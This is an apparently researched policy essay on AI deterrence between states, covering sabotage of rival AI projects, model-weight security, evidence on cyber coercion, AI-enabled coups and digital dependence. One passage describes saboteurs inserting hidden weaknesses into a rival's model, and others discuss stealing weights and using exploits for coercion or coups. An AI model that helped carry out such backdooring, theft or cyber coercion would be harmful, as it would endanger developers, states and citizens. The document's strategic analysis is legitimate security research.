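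Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the theory against its critics. It rests on several premises:

- A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even nuclear powers.
- Its rivals could not trust a promise that it would not do so.
- The likeliest route to such power is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. A small lead could then grow very quickly.
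- Rivals would notice the recursion in time.
- They could disrupt it, because AI projects depend on huge data centers, fragile chip supplies and companies with weak security.
- Faced with escalating sabotage, the leading state would prefer to slow down.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed the third premise in similar terms. Hendrycks and Khoja quote him as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

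In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review, Delaney roughly estimates the odds that the argument holds, with the United States as leader and China as saboteur. The review gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's guesses, and the last two depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

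In this theory, the state that is behind usually threatens the state in front. Most of the same objections apply when a leader attacks a laggard to extend its lead, because the leader still has to find the right target, do lasting damage and avoid a ruinous response.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether a lead in AI would bring dominance, because China was only about six months behind when they wrote and could probably steal American models. A reply published with their article points out that a small gap in time can become a large gap in ability if research speeds up. If AI made research ten times faster, a leader six months ahead could do the equivalent of five years' work before its rival caught up.

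### What a rival can see

Neither side can time its sabotage well without knowing how far the other's AI project has advanced. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centers may not reveal this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. A spy agency watching only for large data centers could miss another such advance, or mistake an ordinary cloud service for a bid for dominance.

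False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one in 20 large projects is truly threatening, and an agency flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Only about a third of its alarms would be right, so if it sabotaged every project it flagged, it would mostly hit harmless ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their proposals. They also say that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years, which would leave time to respond. Arnold worries about a breakthrough that takes days. Companies tend to keep their strongest models private, which makes such a breakthrough harder to detect in time.

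A government with a cyber lead may be able to read a rival laboratory's internal test results. Sabotage puts that access at risk, because the victim may find the intruder while investigating the damage. The attacker could then no longer tell how much time it had gained. Axelrod and Iliev modeled this choice between using a resource and saving it.

### How long the damage would last

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. The harms differ greatly in how long they last.

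| Target | Harm | How the developer could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Lost or corrupted progress | Return to a saved copy |
| Power supply | Machines stand idle | Repair the supply or move the work |
| Data center | Damaged buildings and chips | Rebuild, or use another site |
| Trust in a model | Fear of hidden tampering | Retrain from a copy it trusts |
| Model weights | A rival has a copy | It cannot take the copy back |

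MIRI's main objection is that sabotage delays a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good copy. A developer that saves a copy every day loses about a day of training if it notices an attack at once, and a month if the attack corrupts the model so subtly that nobody notices for that long.

At a month of delay per successful attack, an attacker would need six successes to cause the six-month delay in Delaney's definition. If each attack had a 70% chance of working, all six would work only 12% of the time, and the victim would learn from each one. An attack that destroys equipment could cause more delay at once, but MIRI doubts that it would reach enough equipment, because AI chips sit in many places, vary in design and belong to different organizations. Operators could also limit the damage by turning off the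 power. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

Delaney gives reasons to expect longer delays. AI computing is still concentrated in a few large sites. An attacker might insert a hidden weakness into a model, or merely claim to have done so, and the developer might then refuse to trust the model with military work. Backups are less useful against this kind of attack because the developer may not know which copies are clean. The harm would last until the developer's engineers could prove a model safe, which they may be unable to do.

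The theft of model weights is the most durable loss, because backups cannot undo it. A comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts such theft as a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft therefore suits a project that is behind. A leader that wants to stay ahead gains little from stealing weaker weights, except knowledge of how its rival works.

Open-weight models pose another problem for the leader. If the United States had erased every copy of GLM-5.3 at Z.ai in September 2026, the company could have downloaded its own model again. Z.ai had also needed only two months of extra training to get from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. To hold back such a developer, an attacker would have to keep disrupting its computers or its staff's work.

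### Red lines and retaliation

Deterrence works better when each side knows what will provoke the other. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at a huge fleet of AI systems that designs the next generation of AI by itself. MIRI thinks this line is dangerously late. AI also takes over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. An earlier line, such as one at models that could do this research, would also cover many ordinary programming models.

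MIRI also considers the plan circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but MIRI argues that a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would prefer earlier limits that outsiders can monitor, such as limits on advanced chip factories or the concentration of computing power.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague red line can still deter. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response. They add that states could clarify their limits through talks and, if talks failed, through small acts of sabotage.

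That last suggestion fits badly with covert cyberattacks. Stuxnet worked partly because its victims did not recognize it as an attack. A developer whose training run fails may blame its own engineers and so never learn that it has crossed a line. If the attacker identifies itself, the message is clear but retaliation becomes more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution. That is true of physically slowing a project, but much less true of communicating a limit.

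Retaliation could cancel the attacker's gains. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays its rival by two months, extending the lead to eight. If the rival retaliates and delays the leader by three months, the lead shrinks to five months, one month less than before the attack.

Retaliation could also go well beyond AI. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might accept American dominance in AI rather than risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defense against a state seeking total power. But a victim that considers its project peaceful is unlikely to agree, and the attacker's judgment may rest on poor intelligence.

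A RAND critique, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also argues that the threat of sabotage may fail even if the target believes it. A state loses about as much by stopping its project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat could still push developers toward less dangerous methods and make them spend money on protection. Those benefits are more modest than preventing a bid for dominance.

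Two later RAND proposals rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough that a rival would gain little by attacking it.

### What it takes to protect model weights

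RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could withstand. Level 1 is enough against amateurs. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. Level 5 is for a developer that a leading state has made a top-priority target. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* reports that the RAND study identifies 38 ways to steal weights.

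Security Level 5 is some years away. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 requirements, with the goal of developers reaching that level by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan them years ahead. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it.

The levels concern theft, and protection from theft can conflict with protection from sabotage. Storing copies of the weights in more places makes a model harder to destroy but easier to steal. A rival might also want research methods, which guarding the weights does not protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these methods are spread across code, messages and people's memories, and that someone can reveal a valuable one in a brief conversation.

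Better security also weakens MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable. Delaney therefore lists not pursuing security level 5 among the policies that supporters of MAIM might favor. That policy would have a serious drawback, because thieves could also exploit the weaknesses left open for a rival's saboteurs.

The leading AI developer can make its projects harder to attack by searching its own systems for flaws with a model its rivals do not have. While the lead lasts, it may be able to sabotage a laggard that cannot easily hack back. The laggard could still turn to spies, dishonest employees or missiles. A cyber lead may make the mutual threat of sabotage less equal and push the weaker side toward more dangerous forms of attack.

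### Attacks on AI infrastructure by December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, no state is publicly known to have sabotaged an AI developer's models or training runs through a cyberattack. This is weak evidence that none has tried. Stuxnet did much of its damage before anyone outside the operation knew it existed, and a company may not want to announce that someone has tampered with its model.

States have, however, attacked data centers with drones. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Ukraine hit three of the six Russian data centers of Yandex, an internet company that also develops AI, and that two of them shut down completely. One site held two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI. *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (Meduza, 2026) reports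 that this site was on the grounds of a machine-tool plant, and that it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit the data center or the plant. Russia had been striking Ukrainian data centers since September.

Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers are the closest public case to state sabotage of an AI developer, but slowing Russian AI may have been only a side effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicts that the strikes will set Russia back, because sanctions make it hard to replace the American chips in Yandex's supercomputers. It predicts almost no effect on the global AI race, since Russia was already years behind. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) also reports strikes on the bank Sber and the social network VKontakte, and cites experts who think repairs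 could take months or years.

Iranian drones had already damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of those sites. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. An AI company with spare computing power could also resume work elsewhere from copies of its weights, but few companies have enough spare chips to replace a large training center.

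Wildeford and Delaney argued that missile strikes on data centers were unacceptable, while AI training was a normal activity. The norm against such strikes is weaker after the 2026 attacks, at least between countries already at war. The attacks are weaker evidence of whether the United States or China would risk a strike in peacetime, when it could start a war.

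## Studies of whether cyber advantages yield coercive or political power

A cyberattack can sabotage a rival by making its machines fail, but it coerces the rival only if the rival's leaders decide to give way. Most scholars who have studied cyberattacks between states think such attacks rarely succeed at coercion, but nearly all of their evidence predates AI models that can find thousands of software flaws.

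### What a threat needs

*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) sets out four conditions for coercion. The attacker has to make clear what it wants and what will happen if it doesn't get it. The target has to believe the threat, and the threatened harm has to be worse for it than giving way. The target also needs reassurance that the harm won't come anyway after it complies. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace* uses the same four conditions.

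A simple inequality combines them. Let H be the harm, p the chance that the target suffers it after refusing, q the chance that it suffers it after complying, and B the cost of complying. Giving way makes sense only if

(p − q)H > B.

Suppose an attacker threatens $10 billion of damage to a power grid, with p at 60% and q at 10%. The target should then be willing to make concessions worth up to $5 billion. But if the attacker names the grid or the flaw, the target can patch or disconnect the machines. If that cuts p to 20%, the target should concede no more than $1 billion. A vaguer threat protects the exploit but is harder to believe. Missiles don't have this problem because seeing one doesn't enable an enemy to disable it.

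An attacker that hides its identity also leaves the target unsure whom to obey and whether obeying would stop the attacks.

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Gartzke argues that cyberwar alone cannot conquer anyone and usually cannot coerce them. Harm to the victim does not automatically benefit the attacker. The Belfer Center's *Making Sense of Cyberwar*, a short version of the argument, concludes that cyberattacks mostly help countries that already have military and economic power, because those countries can exploit the disruption.

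Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyber weapons do not last. How long one works depends on the flaw it exploits, how the attacker gains access, and the skill of the attacker and defender. Smeets thinks this short life favors great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing weapons that stop working. It may also explain why states use hacking far more for spying than for attacks.

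### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) attributes the poor results of cyber operations to a trade-off. An attacker wants to act quickly, do a lot of harm and control the effects, but improving one of these usually makes the others worse. Working fast leaves less time to study the target. Hitting more machines raises the risk of discovery, which usually ends the operation.

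Two Russian attacks on Ukraine in 2017 illustrate the trade-off. Sandworm, a military intelligence unit, built NotPetya in about six months. NotPetya spread by itself, disabled some 500,000 computers in Ukraine, by one expert's estimate, and cost the country about 0.5% of that year's output. It also escaped to 65 countries, including Russia, and led to American sanctions. Sandworm took twelve months to build BadRabbit, which did not spread automatically, and released it in October 2017. BadRabbit hit only about 200 targets, mostly in Russia, and achieved nothing measurable. Neither attack changed Ukraine's policy of moving closer to the European Union.

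Jason Healey objected in Lawfare that this theory ignores several important factors. Maschmeyer replied there that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. If so, a government with only a few months before its rivals catch up is badly placed, because the deadline makes its goals more urgent.

Maschmeyer thinks cyber operations are most likely to be useful in two situations. One is a long, low-stakes contest between a strong state and a weak one. Such a contest may take decades, so it does not suit a brief lead. The other is a contest between nuclear powers that expect an eventual war, such as the United States and China, because open force is so dangerous that even a weak alternative may look attractive.

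### Counting concessions

In a 2019 Cato Institute paper, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, using a dataset they maintain with Ryan Maness. Some operations involved thousands of separate intrusions. Only 11 of the 272 operations (4%) appear to have won even a temporary concession. Most of the 11 were long American counterespionage campaigns, usually against China or Russia. All 11 came alongside other pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats, so hacking may have contributed little to some of the concessions.

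The 4% figure probably understates how well coercion works when states attempt it, since 148 of the operations were espionage, which usually involves no demands. But even if all 11 concessions came from the other 124 operations, the success rate would be only about 9%. Other kinds of coercion often fail too. Comment Central's *Cyber Strategy*, a hostile review of the three scholars' book, reports that they cite a 7% success rate for terrorism and criticizes them for omitting the disputes over such figures.

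The dataset could also miss successes. In *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, Troitskiy (2026) argues that Russia uses deniable cyberattacks and sabotage to warn Western governments without an explicit threat, which lets them comply without anyone noticing. If a government quietly dropped a policy for this reason, the dataset would not count it as a concession. This argument is hard to test because nobody outside that government can tell whether it happened.

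*On Cyber Coercion* (Sharp, 2017) uses the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to examine whether cyber coercion can succeed. Hackers, whom the United States linked to North Korea, destroyed and leaked the company's data and demanded that it drop a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Sony canceled the release after someone also threatened violence against cinemas, then released the film about a week later. The concession was brief, and Sony probably made it largely because of the threat of physical violence.

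### Hackers and soldiers in Ukraine

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, tested whether cyberattacks changed the fighting in eastern Ukraine. They collected records of 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 acts of physical violence, mostly from 2014 to early 2016, and counted only events that more than one source had reported. They calculated daily totals of cyberattacks and violent acts for each side. They then used a statistical model to test whether a jump in one of these four totals helped to predict the others over the following days, after allowing for elections, ceasefires and holidays.

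Fighting by one side predicted fighting by the other. After 30 days, government operations explained 12% of the variation in rebel violence, and rebel attacks explained 7% of the variation in government operations. Cyberattacks explained at most 2% of the variation in either side's violence. The two groups of hackers did not respond to each other. Data from Syria's civil war, with 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence, gave a similar result.

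These findings are strong evidence about common attacks that flood a website with traffic or deface it, but much weaker evidence about rare attacks on power grids or weapons. Kostyuk and Zhukov also left out several long spying campaigns because their intensity did not vary from day to day. Some experts they interviewed thought Russia held back from more aggressive attacks to protect its existing access for spying.

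### Viasat and the weeks after it

*Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman, 2022) describes how Russian military intelligence broke into a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat on February 24, 2022, an hour before troops crossed the border to begin the full invasion of Ukraine. The attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Some modems stayed offline for more than two weeks, and Viasat had to ship tens of thousands of replacements.

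It is still unclear whether the Viasat hack helped the Russian army. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications" but later said that the military had used Viasat only as a backup. Ukrainian commanders defending Kyiv lost contact with their front-line troops, but they blamed jamming. Bateman finds it plausible that the hack made the loss of contact worse. Terminals for Starlink, another satellite network, began arriving four days after the attack.

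Russia could not keep up the pace. Microsoft found that destructive attacks hit 22 Ukrainian organizations in the first week, but only about three a week over the next five weeks and one a week by mid-April. New kinds of destructive software also stopped appearing. Bateman thinks Russia lacked the capacity to sustain its opening effort beyond a few weeks, while Ukraine had strong defenses and a lot of help from foreign companies.

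T4P's *Cyberspace as Another Front of War* reports that Ukraine registered 1,350 cyber incidents in 2021 and nearly 6,000 in 2025, though better detection may account for part of the rise. Researchers linked to the Ukrainian government told The Record that Russia hacked energy companies in late 2022 just before it fired missiles at the power system. The missiles did far more damage than the hacking. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren't* finds that hacking had no meaningful battlefield effect in the conflict between Israel and Iran either, although both countries are very capable of cyberattacks.

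Carnegie Endowment (2023) warns that attackers learn from such wars, so their lessons may not hold.

### How AI could change the result

Bateman wrote that an army would need huge cyber forces, or a quick way to replace used-up tools, to make cyberattacks matter in a long war. AI could supply both. Once a frontier model can build exploits in hours, a state may no longer run out of them after a few weeks. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that American cyber operations take weeks or months because the military inherited a spy agency's habits, not because the technology requires that much time. If so, a faster organization would get more from the same model.

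AI could also weaken Maschmeyer's trade-off. The hackers behind NotPetya used a program that spread blindly because they could not direct an attack on each victim by hand. A state with thousands of AI agents could assign one to each target and have it check where it was before doing any harm. The state could then cause widespread damage without losing control.

Attackers would still risk being discovered, because AI has improved less at staying hidden than at building exploits. If an attacker broke into 50 companies and each had a 3% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one noticed would be 78%, and that company could warn the others.

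A large stock of flaws would also make threats more credible, because revealing one flaw as proof would use up only 1% of a stock of 100 but half of a stock of two. The attacker could publish a hash of each of 100 flaw reports, as Anthropic does for its findings, and let the target choose any three to open. If only half the reports described real flaws, there would be only about a 12% chance that all three were real. The target would therefore learn that the stock was large, while the other 97 flaws stayed secret.

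However, holding many flaws does not by itself give access to a particular power grid, and the demonstration would also prompt the target's engineers to look for the other 97 flaws.

An attacker would find it harder to convince a target that complying will stop the attacks, because a target that fixes one flaw or gives in to one demand knows that the attacker's model will find more flaws next week. In the earlier example, suppose AI raises the chance of harm after refusing from 60% to 90%, and the chance of harm after complying from 10% to 50%. The threat would then be worth $4 billion, $1 billion less than before.

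Goldstein argues in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security* that automated attackers have fundamentally changed the balance between offense and defense. Goldstein quotes Hendrycks, who expects power and water systems to stay vulnerable because operators are afraid to update them. CSIS is more skeptical and thinks AI has mainly made existing methods faster and cheaper. The malware LAMEHUG, which Russian hackers built with an AI model inside it, showed no meaningful gain in effectiveness. That example predates widespread access to the strongest models, but Goldstein published within weeks of the Mythos announcement and had no record of attacks to draw on.

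The harm an attacker can do is only one part of coercion. *Small and Unthreatening* (Johansmeyer, 2026) calls for more offensive cyber operations because the financial damage from incidents such as WannaCry and NotPetya was limited and reversible. Such damage makes attacks safer to use, but also less frightening to a government that can wait for repairs. *Minding the Gap* (Lonergan, 2025) examines why scholars and practitioners still disagree about whether cyber coercion is feasible and useful.

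### Spending a short lead on something that lasts

A government may not need to coerce anyone if it can use the months of its lead to obtain something that rivals cannot take back by patching.

| Use of the lead | What the attacker keeps after the patch | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden access | A way back into the network | The skill to stay hidden |
| Stolen secrets | The copies | People who can understand and use them |
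| Stolen money | The money | A way to spend it |
| Linked military strike | Captured territory or destroyed weapons | Forces that can win the battle |

Installing a fix keeps new intruders out but does not remove one who is already inside. In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (2025), Hurel and Mott study pre-positioning, in which a state gains hidden access to a network so that it can disrupt it later. If an attacker entered 100 networks and defenders found and removed 5% of the remaining intrusions each month, the attacker would still be inside about 29 after two years. If defenders used AI to find 15% a month, it would be inside only two. An attacker can therefore keep hidden access after losing the lead that produced it, but only while the victims are slow to search.

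Stolen secrets are easier to keep than other gains from cyber operations. A year into the war in Ukraine, the German think tank SWP concluded that intelligence was still the most valuable product of cyber operations. But Bateman found that Russia gained little military benefit from its cyber spying, partly because its commanders did not fight in a way that used precise information. Stolen files also go out of date, which may take decades for a weapon design but less than a day for a list of troop positions.

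Stealing money is the most direct way to gain from hacking, because it does not depend on the victim's decisions. North Korean operations stole about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to CSIS. The theft from Binance in October 2026 was about three times that amount, and no one has shown that it required a Mythos-class model. Such sums matter a great deal to a small, isolated country but would hardly change the position of the United States or China.

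A cyberattack could bring the largest gains when it supports a military strike. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) describes how hackers could blind early-warning radar so that aircraft approach unseen, or disrupt the systems commanders use to give orders. Such an attack has to work for only a few hours, so repairs the next day would come too late. Bateman notes that the United States and Israel have used hacking to help strikes on high-value targets. The Viasat hack applied the same idea on a larger scale, but Russia still failed to take Kyiv. A cyber lead used this way is therefore worth most to a government that already has a strong military and is willing to start or escalate a war.

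### Power at home

A government that hacks its own citizens avoids many of these difficulties. It can read an opponent's messages without making a threat that would prompt the opponent to update their phone. It also has police, prosecutors and sometimes state television to use what it learns.

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone used the commercial spyware Pegasus 33 times in 2019 to hack the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the Polish opposition's election campaign that year. Polish state television broadcast altered versions of his messages. The governing party won the election, but nobody can say whether the hacking made a difference. The opposition came to power four years later.

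AI would make it cheaper both to break into phones for this kind of surveillance and to read the data collected. Governments have had to buy phone exploits from specialist companies, and they need people to read the data. Spending half an hour a day on each of 10,000 phones would take 625 people working eight-hour shifts. A model could do most of that reading, and involving fewer people would lower the risk that someone leaks the program or refuses to take part. The phone maker may fix the flaw within months, but the fix won't free people already imprisoned or change the result of an election already held.

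A small group could also use a cyber lead to seize control of a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists exclusive access to powerful AI abilities, including hacking, among the main ways AI could help a few people take power. Coups depend heavily on communications. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan called his supporters into the streets in a video call aired on another channel. Plotters with a large stock of exploits might have silenced the other channels and the phone networks.

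A coup can succeed or fail in a day, so even a cyber advantage lasting a few weeks would be long enough, and the winners could then control the courts and the army for years. But Maschmeyer thinks cyber operations alone probably cannot cause regime change. Hackers cannot physically occupy a parliament, so plotters would still need soldiers or police to obey them, or at least not to intervene. The danger is greatest when the plotters already command some of these forces and need hacking only to keep the others from organizing.

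Developers can make misuse harder by keeping records that no single executive can erase and by requiring several people to approve offensive use of an unrestricted model. These controls are weaker if the government orders offensive use and forbids the company to discuss it.

### What a developer can demand from governments

Goldstein wrote in April that only the AI industry, not the government, could contain the risks of models like Mythos. Whoever controls such a model can offer protection to some countries and withhold it from others. A company can therefore gain bargaining power without threatening an attack, which would be a crime and would probably destroy the company.

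How much an AI developer can ask of a government depends on how soon competitors will catch up. Suppose early access to a model is worth $100 million a month to a government, and an equally good substitute will arrive in five months. The government should give no more than about $500 million for access, whether in money or in favorable laws. If a competitor is two weeks behind, the limit falls to about $50 million. Goldstein cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic, but GPT-5.5 came out later the same month and did nearly as well as Anthropic's model in several tests. Governments that only wanted to find ordinary flaws therefore soon had a second supplier.

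A developer has even less power over its own government, which can restrict exports, cancel contracts or take the company to court. After the Commerce Department's order in June, Anthropic promised officials more early access.

But a government cannot easily do without the best model either. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to court. The Pentagon still used Mythos to find and patch flaws in government systems.

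Foreign governments are in the weakest position because they have no legal authority over an American developer and can lose access if the US government changes its mind. They would be weaker still in a war, when waiting five months for a substitute could be disastrous. Western technology companies gave Ukraine an extraordinary amount of help in 2022. Bateman asks whether they would do as much for Taiwan, since they might have far more business to lose in China.

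## Evidence on digital dependence as a weakness of the leading state

A government that leads in AI and hacking may hesitate to use its lead, because its own banks, hospitals and power companies run on computers that an enemy could attack in return. American officials have cited fear of such retaliation to explain why they held back. The evidence that this fear would restrain a leading state in a serious conflict is much weaker.

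### Clarke and Knake's scores

In *Cyber War* (2010), Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, and Robert Knake scored five countries on offense, defense and dependence on computer networks. Countries that rely less on networks get a higher dependence score, so a higher total is better.

| Country | Offense | Dependence | Defense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 2 | 9 | 7 | 18 |
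| Russia | 7 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| China | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Iran | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| United States | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 |

The United States scores highest on offense but lowest overall. North Korea ranks first because it has little to lose and can easily cut its few links to the outside world. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that North Korea cannot guarantee electricity everywhere.

This ranking depends on giving the three scores equal weight. If offense counted three times as much, the United States would rise from last place to second and North Korea would fall from first to fourth. Readers also cannot check where the scores came from. Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2010) criticizes the book for having no footnotes or references, and a Wired review quoted on Berkman Klein Center's *Cyber War* page found much of its evidence easy to debunk.

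Later rankings that also included defense put the United States first. C4ISRNET's *Who can match the US as a cyber superpower* (2021) describes a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, whose seven categories included dependence and resilience. The study placed the United States alone in the top tier and North Korea in the third. The Belfer Center's *National Cyber Power Index 2022* ranked the United States first overall and third on defense, behind Australia and Ukraine, according to SecureWorld. These rankings do not refute Clarke and Knake's main point, because the most powerful country can still have the most to lose.

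### Armies that need their networks

Dependence could also make war more likely. In a 2019 paper, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider described a "capability/vulnerability paradox": computers make an army stronger, but an army that cannot fight without them gives its enemy a reason to attack them first. Schneider had applied the idea to the American military in a piece for CNAS (2016), a Washington think tank. Michigan Public (2010) reported that no military relied more on data networks than America's, whose unmanned aircraft sent video home around the clock.

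Suppose a digital army has a strength of 100 with its networks working and 40 without them, while its less digital opponent has 60 and 50. The digital army is far stronger until someone disables its networks, and weaker afterward. Its opponent therefore has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis, and the digital army, knowing this, has a reason to strike even earlier.

Clarke and Knake's argument suggests that a digitally dependent leading state should be cautious, while Schneider's suggests that it may be in a hurry to attack. Both can be right, because a state with exposed civilian networks may avoid small cyberattacks in peacetime but attack quickly once it thinks a war is coming. A temporary lead in AI would add to the pressure to attack quickly, because the state would have less chance of disabling its rival first once the rival had an equal model.

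### Why Washington held back in 2012

The best evidence of restraint comes from *Strengths Become Vulnerabilities* (2018), by Jack Goldsmith and Stuart Russell. Goldsmith is a Harvard law professor, and Russell was a British government official, not the AI researcher of the same name. They argue that the United States is unusually exposed to spying, propaganda, leaks of stolen files and minor disruption because of qualities people usually admire, including its rich companies, free press and respect for law.

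In 2012, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, later recalled that officials had prepared several cyberattacks in reply and at first wanted to use them. They dropped the plan after Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner argued that the banks could not withstand Iran's next response. President Obama reportedly hesitated to retaliate against Russia before the 2016 election for a similar reason.

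Geithner's argument is direct evidence that dependence affected a decision, but Goldsmith and Russell acknowledge that officials may also have wanted to protect nuclear diplomacy with Iran. Dependence also had not stopped the United States from sabotaging Iran's centrifuges with Stuxnet earlier, when American banks were about as exposed. One likely difference is that Stuxnet's planners hoped Iran would never identify the attack, whereas the source of any retaliation for the bank attacks would have been obvious.

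Goldsmith and Russell also ask why the United States, with the world's strongest military, could not threaten to escalate further. They suggest that minor cyberattacks do not give it a legal right to respond with force, and that cyber tools are cheap enough for a weak country to continue through many rounds of escalation. Trade ties can also discourage retaliation. The Obama administration was slow to impose severe sanctions on China over stolen business secrets, partly because China could punish American companies operating there.

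The United States also could not easily retaliate in kind for that theft. If it stole a Chinese company's payment technology, it would have to choose which American company to give the technology to. Because few American companies are state-owned, the government would have no fair way to choose.

Goldsmith and Russell do not claim that the harms of a digital society outweigh the benefits. They say they cannot measure either.

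### Where the exposure comes from

A country with more connected machines gives attackers more targets, but the number of machines matters less than how much depends on each one. Clarke and Knake wanted to secure the power grid before most other things. Terebrate's *Book Review* (2013) explains that nearly every other essential service stops when the power fails.

When many organisations depend on the same software supplier, one failure can disable them all. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different supplier, and each supplier has an independent 1% chance of a disastrous failure in a year. On average, one hospital fails each year, and the chance that all 100 fail is practically zero. If all 100 use the same supplier, the average is still one a year, but there is a 1% chance that every hospital fails at once. That would be more harmful than the same number of failures spread over time, because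 patients would have no other hospital to go to.

Rich countries computerized early, so they have many old systems that nobody can update. A factory or water plant may keep its controllers for decades.

Legal limits on government make defense harder in an open society. Private companies own most American networks, and Goldsmith and Russell point out that the government has only limited access to them. Chinese officials, by contrast, can demand source code and order immediate shutdowns. The Republic of Agora (2025) notes that China, Iran and Russia have worked to isolate their domestic internet, which a democracy committed to free speech cannot do.

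Open societies can still have strong defenses, however. The same article credits Ukraine with limiting the damage from repeated Russian attacks on its power grid, banks and communications through defenses it built over a decade. Ukraine had a free press and elections for most of that time.

### NotPetya

In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to accounting software that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. The malware spread using the stolen exploit EternalBlue and passwords it collected from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network.

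The NotPetya malware spread from companies' offices in Ukraine to their networks elsewhere. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and lost up to $300 million. The American drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

The $10 billion figure, often used to show how vulnerable rich countries are, is small relative to their economies. If the entire loss had fallen on the United States, it would have been about 0.05% of American output for the year, a tenth of the share that Ukraine lost. The more connected country had more money at risk but could absorb the loss far more easily. Maersk also completed its huge reinstallation in about ten days, which a poorer organization might not have managed.

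### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft calculated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines. But airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of them, and Delta alone canceled about 7,000 flights. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

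The CrowdStrike outage is a useful measure of shared dependence because it was an accident, so nobody chose the targets to make the damage look large. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed stayed down, and staff had to repair many by hand. Six days later, the company said 97% of its Windows installations were running again.

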